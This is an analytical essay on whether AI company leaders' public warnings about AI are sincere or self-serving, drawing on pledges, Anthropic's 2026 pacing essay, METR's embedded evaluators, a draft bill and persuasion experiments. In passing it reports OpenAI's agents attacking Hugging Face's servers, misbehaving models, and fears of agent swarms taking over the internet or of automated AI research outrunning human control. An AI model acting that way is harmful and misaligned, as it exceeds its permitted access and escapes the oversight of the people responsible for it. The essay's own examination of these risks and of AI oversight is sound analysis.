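Several AI company leaders have signed warnings about the technology they sell. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in 2023. Elon Musk signed the pause letter, and Amodei also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. We have good evidence that some of them, Amodei in particular, believe AI is dangerous, but much less evidence of what they would give up because of that belief. Their companies' conduct is better evidence of that than their signatures.

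### A confession or an advertisement?

A statement against interest is one that would harm the speaker if people believed it. American courts sometimes admit such a statement even when nobody can question the speaker, because people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. An AI chief executive's warning that AI could kill everyone seems to be a statement of this kind. It might frighten customers, attract regulators and help a future plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes cause cancer. An AI executive who thought the danger was imaginary could likewise deny it, or just keep quiet.

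Cynics say that the warning helps the company. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes and rejects three versions of this charge. In one, the warning is an advertisement, because an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to do a customer's office work. An investor can find this attractive without believing that AI could kill everyone. Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January 2026 about the dangers of very powerful AI also "reads as a positioning statement".

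Another version of the argument is that the warning distracts people from the harms AI does now. Newspapers have limited space, and a story about extinction can displace one about plagiarism or water use. Authors can already sue a company for copying their books, while nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened.

The most popular version, according to Alexander, is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $100 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue could easily pay this, but a startup with $20 million would have to close or sell itself. If the big company then earns more than $100 million a year from the customers of startups that closed, it profits from the law. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, suspects Anthropic of something similar.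 In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects that Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that the company already does.

Some forms of slowdown can favor the leading company. A cap on how capable models may be would let Anthropic's rivals catch up, but a limit on how fast every company improves would preserve Anthropic's lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If that is right, Amodei's support for a slowdown is not a statement against interest.

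The extinction statement contained no specific request, so a reader who agreed with it could have responded by calling for strict rules or by buying shares in an AI company. Whether signing it went against a leader's interest depended on which response the leader expected, which outsiders can only guess.

### Three replies to the cynics

Alexander argues first that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He says most respondents were academics without a company affiliation. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Bengio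 turned to activism the same year. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

This makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the concern. Roughly half of the researchers who answered the survey share it, so it wouldn't be surprising if company leaders were sincerely worried too. But this doesn't show whether any particular leader is sincere, and it has little bearing on whether leaders are acting out of self-interest, because a warning can be both true and profitable.

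What leaders said before they had companies is more direct evidence of their sincerity. In October 2013 Amodei took part in a discussion, with a 62-page transcript, about how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. He did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an "arms race" in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. The same year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who outlined a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Altman's record is similar but shorter. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

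Amodei had no AI products to sell in 2013, so he can't have been advertising them. He could have changed his mind since, but people don't usually become less sincere about an opinion just because it has become useful to them. He also wanted AI companies to cooperate nine years before he proposed that remedy as the head of a leading one. Still, we can't infer from a long-held belief that the rules he now favors are the best ones, or that he would accept rules that hurt Anthropic.

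Alexander's remaining argument is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb" as a matter of self-interest, and this is fairly persuasive. A company can advertise a powerful model by publishing its test scores, without mentioning extinction. Telling a government that your product is dangerous may also invite restrictions like the ones that made Anthropic suspend two models in 2026. If talk of extinction reliably sold AI, we would expect more executives to try it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not sign the extinction statement.

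But a warning can benefit a leader in ways that none of the three plots covers, even if the leader isn't plotting anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Companies compete fiercely for AI researchers, so a reputation for taking the danger seriously is worth a lot of money to Anthropic.

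Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but criticizes his priorities, writing that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". To test this criticism, we have to look at what the leaders do.

### Could the signers simply stop?

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, objected in June 2023 that the people behind these warnings could pause AI if they wanted to. Her objection doesn't apply to the professors who signed, since they had nothing to pause, but it is a serious one for Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. They were asking the world to prioritize a danger that their own staff were helping to create.

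Musk's case looks worse, because he registered the company that became xAI on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the pause letter, and announced it publicly in July. xAI didn't break the letter's terms, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its first model, Grok-1, was weaker than GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. Musk said in July that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. Still, a six-month halt for the leaders would have been very convenient for someone starting from nothing. Musk had warned about AI in public since at least 2014, so he may well have believed the letter. But his signature is weak evidence that he did, because he had a strong reason to sign either way.

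Karpf points to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public and writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it isn't clear that a delay would make anyone safer. Anthropic would have less money for computing power, and its rivals would carry on. But going public also adds shareholders who may resist a costly pause later, so someone who expected to need such a pause soon would have a reason to wait.

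The usual reply to these objections is that a company that stops alone falls behind without reducing the danger much. Suppose five companies are equally advanced, and the head of one thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if they all race ahead. If only that company stops, its customers and staff move to the other four, and the estimate falls to 19%. If all five slow down together, it falls to 10%.

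These numbers don't quite justify carrying on, though. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each percentage point of risk means 80 million expected deaths, which is a lot to weigh against one company. To justify carrying on, a leader has to believe that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing or would make things worse. Amodei believes this. He argues that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by showing that careful practices are possible and pushing others to copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

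He may be right, but this is a very convenient belief for the head of an AI company. If all five leaders think their own company is the safest, at least four of them are wrong. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even the best safety practices are inadequate.

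The reply also applies only to steps that would make a company fall behind in the race. On 9 September 2026, days before Amodei's essay, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute for testing. The company may have had a good reason. But letting the institute test a model would set the company back far less than halting work on it, so fear of losing the race doesn't explain the refusal.

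However, Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. They did this even though nobody forced all their competitors to do the same. This suggests that the concern has some influence on what the companies do, and that a company can slow down a little on its own and still compete.

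### How companies kept earlier pledges

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about AI safety, security and openness. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded each company's public disclosures using a detailed scoring sheet based on eight of these commitments. The average score was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

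The scores measure how much each company disclosed, which isn't a good guide to how much its leader cares. A company that scored zero may have kept its word, guarding its weights well but saying nothing about it, and there are decent security reasons to say little. But when a company says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it kept the commitment or forgot about it. OpenAI got the highest score, 83%, though Karpf trusts its chief executive much less than he trusts Amodei.

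Putting a number in a pledge doesn't help much if outsiders can't check it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team the following May. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to its share. Without those sources, the public would probably not have found out.

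In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, and it later rewrote that promise. Readers therefore had good reason to look closely at the wording of the new promise Amodei made in September 2026.

### What Amodei promised in September 2026

Amodei gave two reasons for writing *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's servers in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He concluded that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps, only one of which Anthropic would take on its own.

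| What Amodei called for | Who has to act | What a breach by Anthropic would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Slower improvement of AI models | "We", with no company named | Nothing that anyone could prove, because he gave no rate or date |
| Outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | Each company, with Anthropic committed now | Anthropic keeps them out, withdraws their access or stops them from reporting incidents |
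| Shared safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | AI companies in democratic countries, with government help | Anthropic rejects terms that its rivals accept |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The U.S. and other democratic governments | None, since Anthropic can't sign treaties |

The call to slow down is the most dramatic part of the essay, but it commits Anthropic to less than any other part. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, and that progress would "still seem fast". A company that changed nothing could claim to be moving more slowly than it might have.

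The promise to admit evaluators is much better because it names an act and the company that has to perform it, and the evaluators would notice if Anthropic broke it. But Anthropic gives up far less by admitting evaluators than it would by slowing down. An insincere leader might also admit them for the praise, so keeping this promise shows less about Amodei's convictions than keeping a promise to slow down would. Its main value is that evaluators could later check promises that require bigger sacrifices, which is also why Amodei called it the key step.

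In November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Stopping would be an enormous sacrifice, but the commitment depends on what the company believes. As long as Anthropic says it doesn't believe this, nobody can show that it should have stopped.

### Did the evaluators arrive?

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got company equipment, a workspace and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

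METR was already working at Anthropic when Amodei made his promise in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic was therefore already doing some of what Amodei promised. That made him more likely to keep the promise, but it was also weaker evidence that he was willing to do something new.

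The harder question was what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two days before the October announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what was published. The companies feared for their trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

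METR published its first results on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to keep out information that could help other AI developers go faster. That aim is reasonable both for a company that fears a race and for one that simply wants to win it.

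Amodei arguably kept his word, since METR published its key findings. However, readers have to trust METR's judgment because they can't check most of the best evidence for it. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material. Without that right, readers could not have told a complete report from a heavily censored one.

Some of the findings Anthropic let METR publish were unwelcome. In a review of the company's August risk report (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the danger of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company with full editorial control might have cut that sentence. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) put this estimate in a headline alongside the calls for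 a slowdown, which was awkward for Amodei but probably didn't upset his investors.

Most of the year the estimate covers came before the essay, so it doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its leader's advice. It could serve as a rough baseline for checking a later promise to slow down. On the benchmark index METR used, scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic slowed its progress by a fifth, the new rate would still be inside that interval, and outsiders might not be able to detect the change.

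Some critics think evaluators like these can't restrain a company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR itself discloses.

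METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work apart from free use of its models, which partly answers the objection about money. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. The company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators. Until somebody else pays the evaluators and guarantees their access, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Doing so would cause it some embarrassment, but it has already withstood the embarrassment of rewriting its pause pledge.

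### A bill that would bind everyone

Support for strict AI laws is a particularly good test of a leader's sincerity, because the excuse that a company would fall behind if it stopped alone doesn't apply. A strict law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, so Anthropic could support one without falling behind them.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider how blocking it would harm the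 developer. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did find some improvements, including good provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

This looks bad for Anthropic, but it doesn't look much like regulatory capture. A company that wanted to use safety rules to drive out small rivals would ask for expensive audits and strict licenses. Evaluators who certify themselves would probably compete to offer cheap, easy audits, which would suit startups. The draft reads more like the work of an ordinary company that doesn't want the government to interfere with its products. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid of rules enforced against itself than of a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

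Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. In a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. He also promised to revise the part about state laws.

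In November, Amodei took a stronger line, writing that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. He also proposed speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. This moved him closer to Karpf, whose *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that companies would slow themselves down if the government strictly enforced the rules and they were liable when their products hacked websites. Amodei, however, thinks liability is not enough without regulation.

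It is hard to know how much credit to give him for the change, because he may have believed all this in October and failed to get it into his company's draft, or he may have given in to critics after the leak. The next bill that Anthropic sends to Congress will be better evidence than either essay, especially if it contains a binding limit on Anthropic that the company's lobbyists could have left out.

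## Do audiences give more weight to costly signatures?

People tend to trust speakers more when they act on their own advice or speak against their own side. Experiments on climate change, solar panels and the Iraq War support this, although a more trusted speaker doesn't always win much more support for a policy. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people take an AI warning more seriously when the speaker gives something up to make it, so we have to infer the answer from these other subjects.

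### A climate scientist with a high energy bill

In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 American adults to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. He advised his audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transportation, and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Someone then asked how much energy he used at home, and participants read one of two randomly assigned answers. In one, he had a modest home with efficient appliances and paid slightly more for green electricity. In the other, he had a large home with a high energy bill and had done nothing about it.

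Attari, Krantz and Weber combined six ratings into a credibility score from −1 to +1. The frugal researcher averaged 0.51 and the wasteful one 0.07, a difference of 22% of the scale's length. Support for most of the policies differed much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, or 5% of its length. For renewable energy, which was popular anyway, the difference was 0.07 points and could be due to chance.

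Participants who found the researcher credible were far more likely to agree with him. Among those who read about a carbon tax, 69 of the 81 who gave him a credibility score above 0.75 supported it, compared with 4 of the 34 who scored him below −0.5. But people who already liked carbon taxes may have found him more credible because he recommended one. Randomly varying his energy bill was a cleaner test, and it had a small effect on support.

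A speaker can apparently win back credibility. In another experiment, 1,772 participants read about a researcher who used to fly all over the world or waste energy at home. If he had since changed his habits, even partly, they found him about as credible as participants in an earlier study had found a researcher with a low carbon footprint. By analogy, someone who leaves an AI company to warn about AI might persuade people as well as someone who never joined one.

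The participants were more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, and nobody checked what they did afterwards. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. The wasteful researcher told his listeners to save energy but didn't do it himself. An AI executive who calls for a coordinated slowdown but keeps building isn't breaking their own advice in the same way, though many readers may think so.

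### Organizers who bought the panels

Between 2012 and 2015, volunteer organizers in a Connecticut campaign tried to persuade their neighbors to install solar panels. *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues, 2018) compared 58 towns and found that organizers who had installed panels through the program recruited 62.8% more residents than those who hadn't. A near-final draft of the same paper, by Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, covers 56 towns and reports a 38% difference, so we shouldn't rely too much on the exact figure.

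Keen organizers might both buy panels and work harder to recruit people, so the team looked at the organizers' roofs. Only people with a suitable roof could install panels, and a roof's shape and shading have little to do with how keen its owner is. When the team used only the differences in installation that roofs could explain, organizers with panels still recruited more people.

The team's explanation is close to Spence's account of education. Someone who tells you that a wild mushroom is safe is more convincing if they eat it, because eating it would be a terrible idea for anyone who thought it was poisonous. In the same way, buying solar panels would seem a waste of money to anyone who didn't believe in them.

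Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested this explanation online. First, 200 people read about an organizer and rated how likely they would be to install solar panels, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 if the organizer had installed them and 3.97 if he hadn't. Another 399 people read a version in which they also overheard the organizer say in confidence what he really thought of solar power. The organizer's beliefs affected these ratings much more than his actions did. The average was 4.89 when he had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when he had panels but privately doubted them.

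If readers of AI statements think the same way, a costly signature should help most when they doubt the signer's sincerity, as many do with company leaders, and add little for a campaigner whose sincerity nobody questions. The size of the effect may also depend on the subject. In a third experiment, 1,206 people read about organizers who promoted less common habits, such as buying carbon offsets for flights or buying only used goods. An organizer's own behavior still mattered, but less than half as much as in the first experiment.

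### Criticism from one's own side

A statement can also be costly because it hurts the speaker's own party. In *Shot by the Messenger* (Baum and Groeling, 2008), 1,610 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw news reports in which members of Congress praised or criticized President George W. Bush, a Republican. The costly statements were criticism from Republicans and praise from Democrats.

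The clearest test is among independents, who had no party of their own to trust. They were about 14 percentage points less likely to disapprove of Bush's handling of national security after Democrats praised him than after Republicans criticized him. When Democrats criticized him or Republicans praised him, as everyone would expect, it made no significant difference which of the two the students saw. (The paper's regression table seems to mislabel a row for independents, because read literally it contradicts the text.)

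Students who supported a party responded mainly to what that party said. Among Republicans, disapproval was nearly 22 points lower after Republican praise than after Republican criticism. Among Democrats, the difference was only 6 points, which could be due to chance. This fits the theory of cheap talk, in which listeners can believe a free message from someone who shares their goals.

The news outlet mattered too. Among students, 77% disapproved of Bush after criticism on a network they thought conservative, compared with 47% after praise on one they thought liberal. When the message matched the network's supposed bias, the gap between criticism and praise was about 7 points and not statistically significant. A warning about AI might likewise persuade more people if it appears in a magazine known for enthusiasm about technology.

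Every group in the experiment saw praise or criticism, so we can't tell which of the two changed opinions. Real Democratic praise of Bush was also so rare that Baum and Groeling had to attribute a Republican senator's words to a Democrat. But Howell and Kriner (2007) reached a similar conclusion with other methods. They compared more than 5,000 congressional speeches about the Iraq War with trends in public support, and ran three experiments within a national survey. Appeals had the most influence when they came from a like-minded speaker or clearly conflicted with the speaker's interests.

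The public has more trouble recognizing when an AI executive is speaking against their own interest. Most voters know that a Republican who attacks a Republican president is hurting the party. But Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that a warning from an AI company may repel customers and attract investors at the same time. Readers who take the warning as a sales pitch won't credit the executive with candor.

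### What politicians notice about a protest

Officials may read a list of signers differently from the public. The closest evidence is about street protests. For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Wouters and Walgrave visited 269 Belgian politicians, including twelve ministers, in 2015 and showed them invented television reports about a demonstration for better treatment of asylum seekers. Across the reports, the crowd was either about 500 people, fewer than expected, or more than 5,000, more than expected. The demonstrators had either one clear message or a mixture of causes, and they were either peaceful or broke shop windows. They had either demonstrated ten days earlier and planned to return the next week, or had no further plans.

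After each report, the politicians rated how important the issue was to them, how far they agreed with the demonstrators and whether they might act. Each rating was on a scale from 0 to 10, and these were the average effects:

| Feature of the protest | Importance | Agreement | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger crowd | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| One clear message | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
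| Peaceful behavior | +0.03 | +0.38 | +0.12 |
| Repeated protests | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.16 |

The size and unity of a protest had significant effects on all three ratings. Wouters and Walgrave measured commitment by whether protests were repeated. Repetition had no significant effect on any of the ratings, though its effect on importance was close to significant. It did make politicians more willing to mention the protest to colleagues.

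The differences between the effects of numbers and commitment are small enough to be due to chance, so this is at most weak evidence for favoring a long list of names over a short list of committed people. The test was also uneven, because the larger crowd was about ten times the size of the smaller one, while the committed demonstrators had only turned up before and planned to do so again. None of them had given up a job or a fortune, so the experiment doesn't show whether a thousand signatures would impress a politician more than ten resignations.

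Politicians also have an electoral reason to consider how many people hold a view, apart from any interest in whether the view is right. Suppose a legislator's office receives 1,000 copies of a form email, which took each sender a few seconds, and 20 personal letters, which took an hour each. If the issue will decide the votes of 5% of the emailers and 60% of the letter writers, the emails represent 50 votes and the letters 12. Each letter is much better evidence that its writer cares, but a legislator who wants to be re-elected should worry more about the emails.

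This reasoning hardly applies to employees of AI companies. Even if all the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* lived in one American state, they would be a tiny part of its electorate. If officials listen to the signers, it is probably for their knowledge of AI, and in that case the number of signers matters mainly as evidence of how many experts agree.

The result for unity may be more relevant to open letters. In the muddled demonstration, some people called for peace in Syria, which no Belgian politician opposed, yet the mix of demands still weakened the protest. Signers of a statement look united because they all endorse the same words, but an official who reads the comments on *Pacing the Frontier* will see that its signers disagree about slowing down.

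The politicians' existing views mattered far more than any of these features. On the importance scale, Wouters and Walgrave's model predicts a rating of 9.4 for the most sympathetic kind of politician and 3.0 for the least. Changing all four features of the protest at once moved the average rating by only about 0.8. Wouters and Walgrave suspect that protests about newer issues are more likely to change minds, which would make AI a more promising subject than asylum. *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019) applies the same method to ordinary citizens and argues that people support demonstrators they can identify with, which may put well-paid AI researchers at a disadvantage.

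### Experiments on AI warnings

Recent experiments on AI messages vary who is speaking, what they say or what they want, but apparently not what they stand to lose by speaking. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that comes fairly close to testing this. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each read a social media post about an AI risk from scientists, an AI company, a government or one of three other sources. They then rated how credible the post was and how much they feared AI. The description gives the design but not the results. Scientists and companies also differ in expertise and motives as well as in what they might lose by giving a warning, so any difference in ratings might not be due to that potential loss.

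Other researchers have varied the demand or the content of the message. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests whether people prefer rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and whether they prefer international rules to national ones. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a "Doomsday" group, whose members read articles about severe dangers to society. When the think tank CFG tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. An advocate who gave up a fortune to warn about extinction might therefore persuade fewer people than one who gave up nothing and talked about jobs.

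People often reject a warning for reasons that have nothing to do with the signers. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. Some of those who disagreed thought that other problems were more urgent or that AI was not a threat yet, and 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Proof that the signers were sincere would not answer any of these objections.

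In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of liberals and conservatives. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face's servers, and both groups found the danger much more plausible. These were focus groups, not a randomized experiment, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script, but the result suggests that a real incident can persuade people who aren't convinced by executives' warnings.

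How much the speaker matters probably also depends on what the audience already knows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk among 89 attendees at the Harvard event about AI extinction rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. There was no comparison group, and the attendees had chosen to come. But newcomers have less knowledge to check a speaker's claims against, so they may also be the people most impressed by a sacrifice.

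Researchers could easily test this directly. They could show all participants the same warning from the same AI employee, but tell only some of them that she had given up $1 million to publish it. They would then need to ask participants separately whether they think she believes the warning, whether it is true, and whether the government should act on it.

### A sincere person can be wrong

Those questions need separate answers because a sacrifice is evidence of what someone believes, and only indirectly of whether the belief is true. Audiences easily confuse the two. Attari, Krantz and Weber's credibility score also mixes them, since it includes ratings of the researcher's sincerity, the quality of his advice and his authority on climate science. Owning a large house might raise doubts about his sincerity, but it doesn't make him worse at climate science or make a carbon tax less effective.

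Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. If it is, 60% of researchers believe it is, and if it isn't, 40% still do. As in the first example of a mild statement, 60% of the believers and 30% of the others would sign. One signature then raises the chance that the signer is a believer from 50% to 67%, but it raises the chance that AI is seriously dangerous only from 50% to 53%.

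Now suppose a researcher gives up a fortune, which only a believer would do. The observer can be certain that the researcher is sincere, but should still put the chance of serious danger at only 60%. Giving up a second fortune would not change that estimate. If researchers judged the danger correctly 90% of the time, a free signature from one of them would raise the estimate to 63%, higher than after the less reliable researcher gave up a fortune.

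People had more reason to treat an organizer's purchase as evidence about solar power in the solar campaign. Someone who has installed panels knows what they cost, how long the work took and whether the electricity bill went down. Similarly, a person who eats a mushroom and stays healthy has shown that it was probably safe. But an employee who gives up equity learns nothing about AI by doing so. We have to judge their accuracy from what they knew beforehand and how good their earlier predictions were.

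Audiences can also see one person's sacrifice without seeing how many others could have made it. The MPR News headline *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), for example, describes the choice of one employee, Jacob Coxon, but not those of colleagues who had seen similar evidence and stayed.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 1% chance of resigning in protest if the company's technology is seriously dangerous and a 0.5% chance if it isn't. About ten people should resign if the danger is serious, and about five if it isn't. If five resign, a reader who started at even odds should lower their estimate of serious danger from 50% to 18%, because the likelihood ratio for five people resigning and 995 staying is about 0.21. A reader who hears only about the five might instead reason that each resignation is twice as likely if the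 danger is serious, multiply to get a ratio of 32, and become 97% sure of serious danger.

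## Do specific demands make a statement more credible, or only smaller?

Specific demands usually reduce the number of people who sign a statement. They also make each signature more credible if most of the people they deter don't share the statement's concern. Who they deter depends on what the statement is specific about.

### Three kinds of specificity

A statement can be specific about the risk, for instance by putting the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, or about the action it requests. It can also request that action from the signer's own employer, which probably matters more to a company leader than exact wording. In June 2026 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI all signed a letter supporting laws that would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, according to The Independent's *Sam Altman joins rivals in call to prevent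 AI-developed bioweapons* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, also signed, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once*. The demand was specific, but the DNA sellers would have to do the screening. The signers may well have been sincere, since screening could be a good way to prevent an attack, but their signatures are weak evidence of which rules they would accept for their own companies.

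The following table compares the four statements from the beginning of this reference:

| | Pause letter (2023) | Extinction statement (2023) | Superintelligence statement (2025) | *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How exact is the claim about risk? | Several dangers, no probability | Extinction, no probability | Several dangers, no probability | Automated AI research could outrun human control, no probability |
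| How exact is the requested act? | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No act | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | Support work on tools for pacing AI |
| Must the signer's employer act? | Only if it trains such systems | No | Only if it is building superintelligence | No, the U.S. government must |
| Signers | 31,810 | About 350 at launch | 134,015 | 1,324 |
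| Who could sign? | Anyone | Experts and public figures | Anyone | Employees of frontier AI companies |
| Leaders who did not sign | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Zuckerberg, Huang | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk | Altman, Hassabis, Musk, Zuckerberg |

The pause letter made the most specific request, but very few signers worked for developers it would have affected, so nearly all of them were asking someone else to stop. The Future of Life Institute explained that its call "addresses a very small pool" of developers.

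The best evidence that demands drive company leaders away comes from the spring of 2023. Meyer noticed that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed the extinction statement two months later, among them Altman, Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton. For Altman and Hassabis, an obvious difference was that the later text contained no demands on their companies. Hinton may have had another reason, because he still worked at Google when the pause letter came out and had left before the extinction statement did. So even when two statements appear only two months apart, a change in wording may not explain a change in who signed.

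### Why the totals mislead

The superintelligence statement has about a hundred times as many signers as *Pacing the Frontier*, but anyone could sign it. On launch day, when it had just over 15,000 signers, the Future of Life Institute asked its followers to sign and share it. A later count of 71,390 included 5,000 people who had signed the same petition through Ekō, a group that runs online campaigns on many subjects.

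The Future of Life Institute says it checks every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the names. These checks make it likely that a signer is a real person, but not that the person knows anything about AI. The total number of signatures doesn't show how many signers work on AI. If one in a hundred does, the list contains about as many people who work on AI as *Pacing the Frontier* does, and if one in ten thousand does, it contains about thirteen.

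*Pacing the Frontier* was open only to employees of frontier AI companies. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) describes all 1,273 people who had signed by 30 July as verified. The figure of 1,324 in the table is from three days later and comes from Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

A total can also change when an organizer checks the names. In May 2023 the pause letter reportedly had over 50,000 signatures, but its web page now shows 31,810. A year after the letter appeared, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) put the number at more than 30,000. The higher figure may have included submissions the institute had not yet checked.

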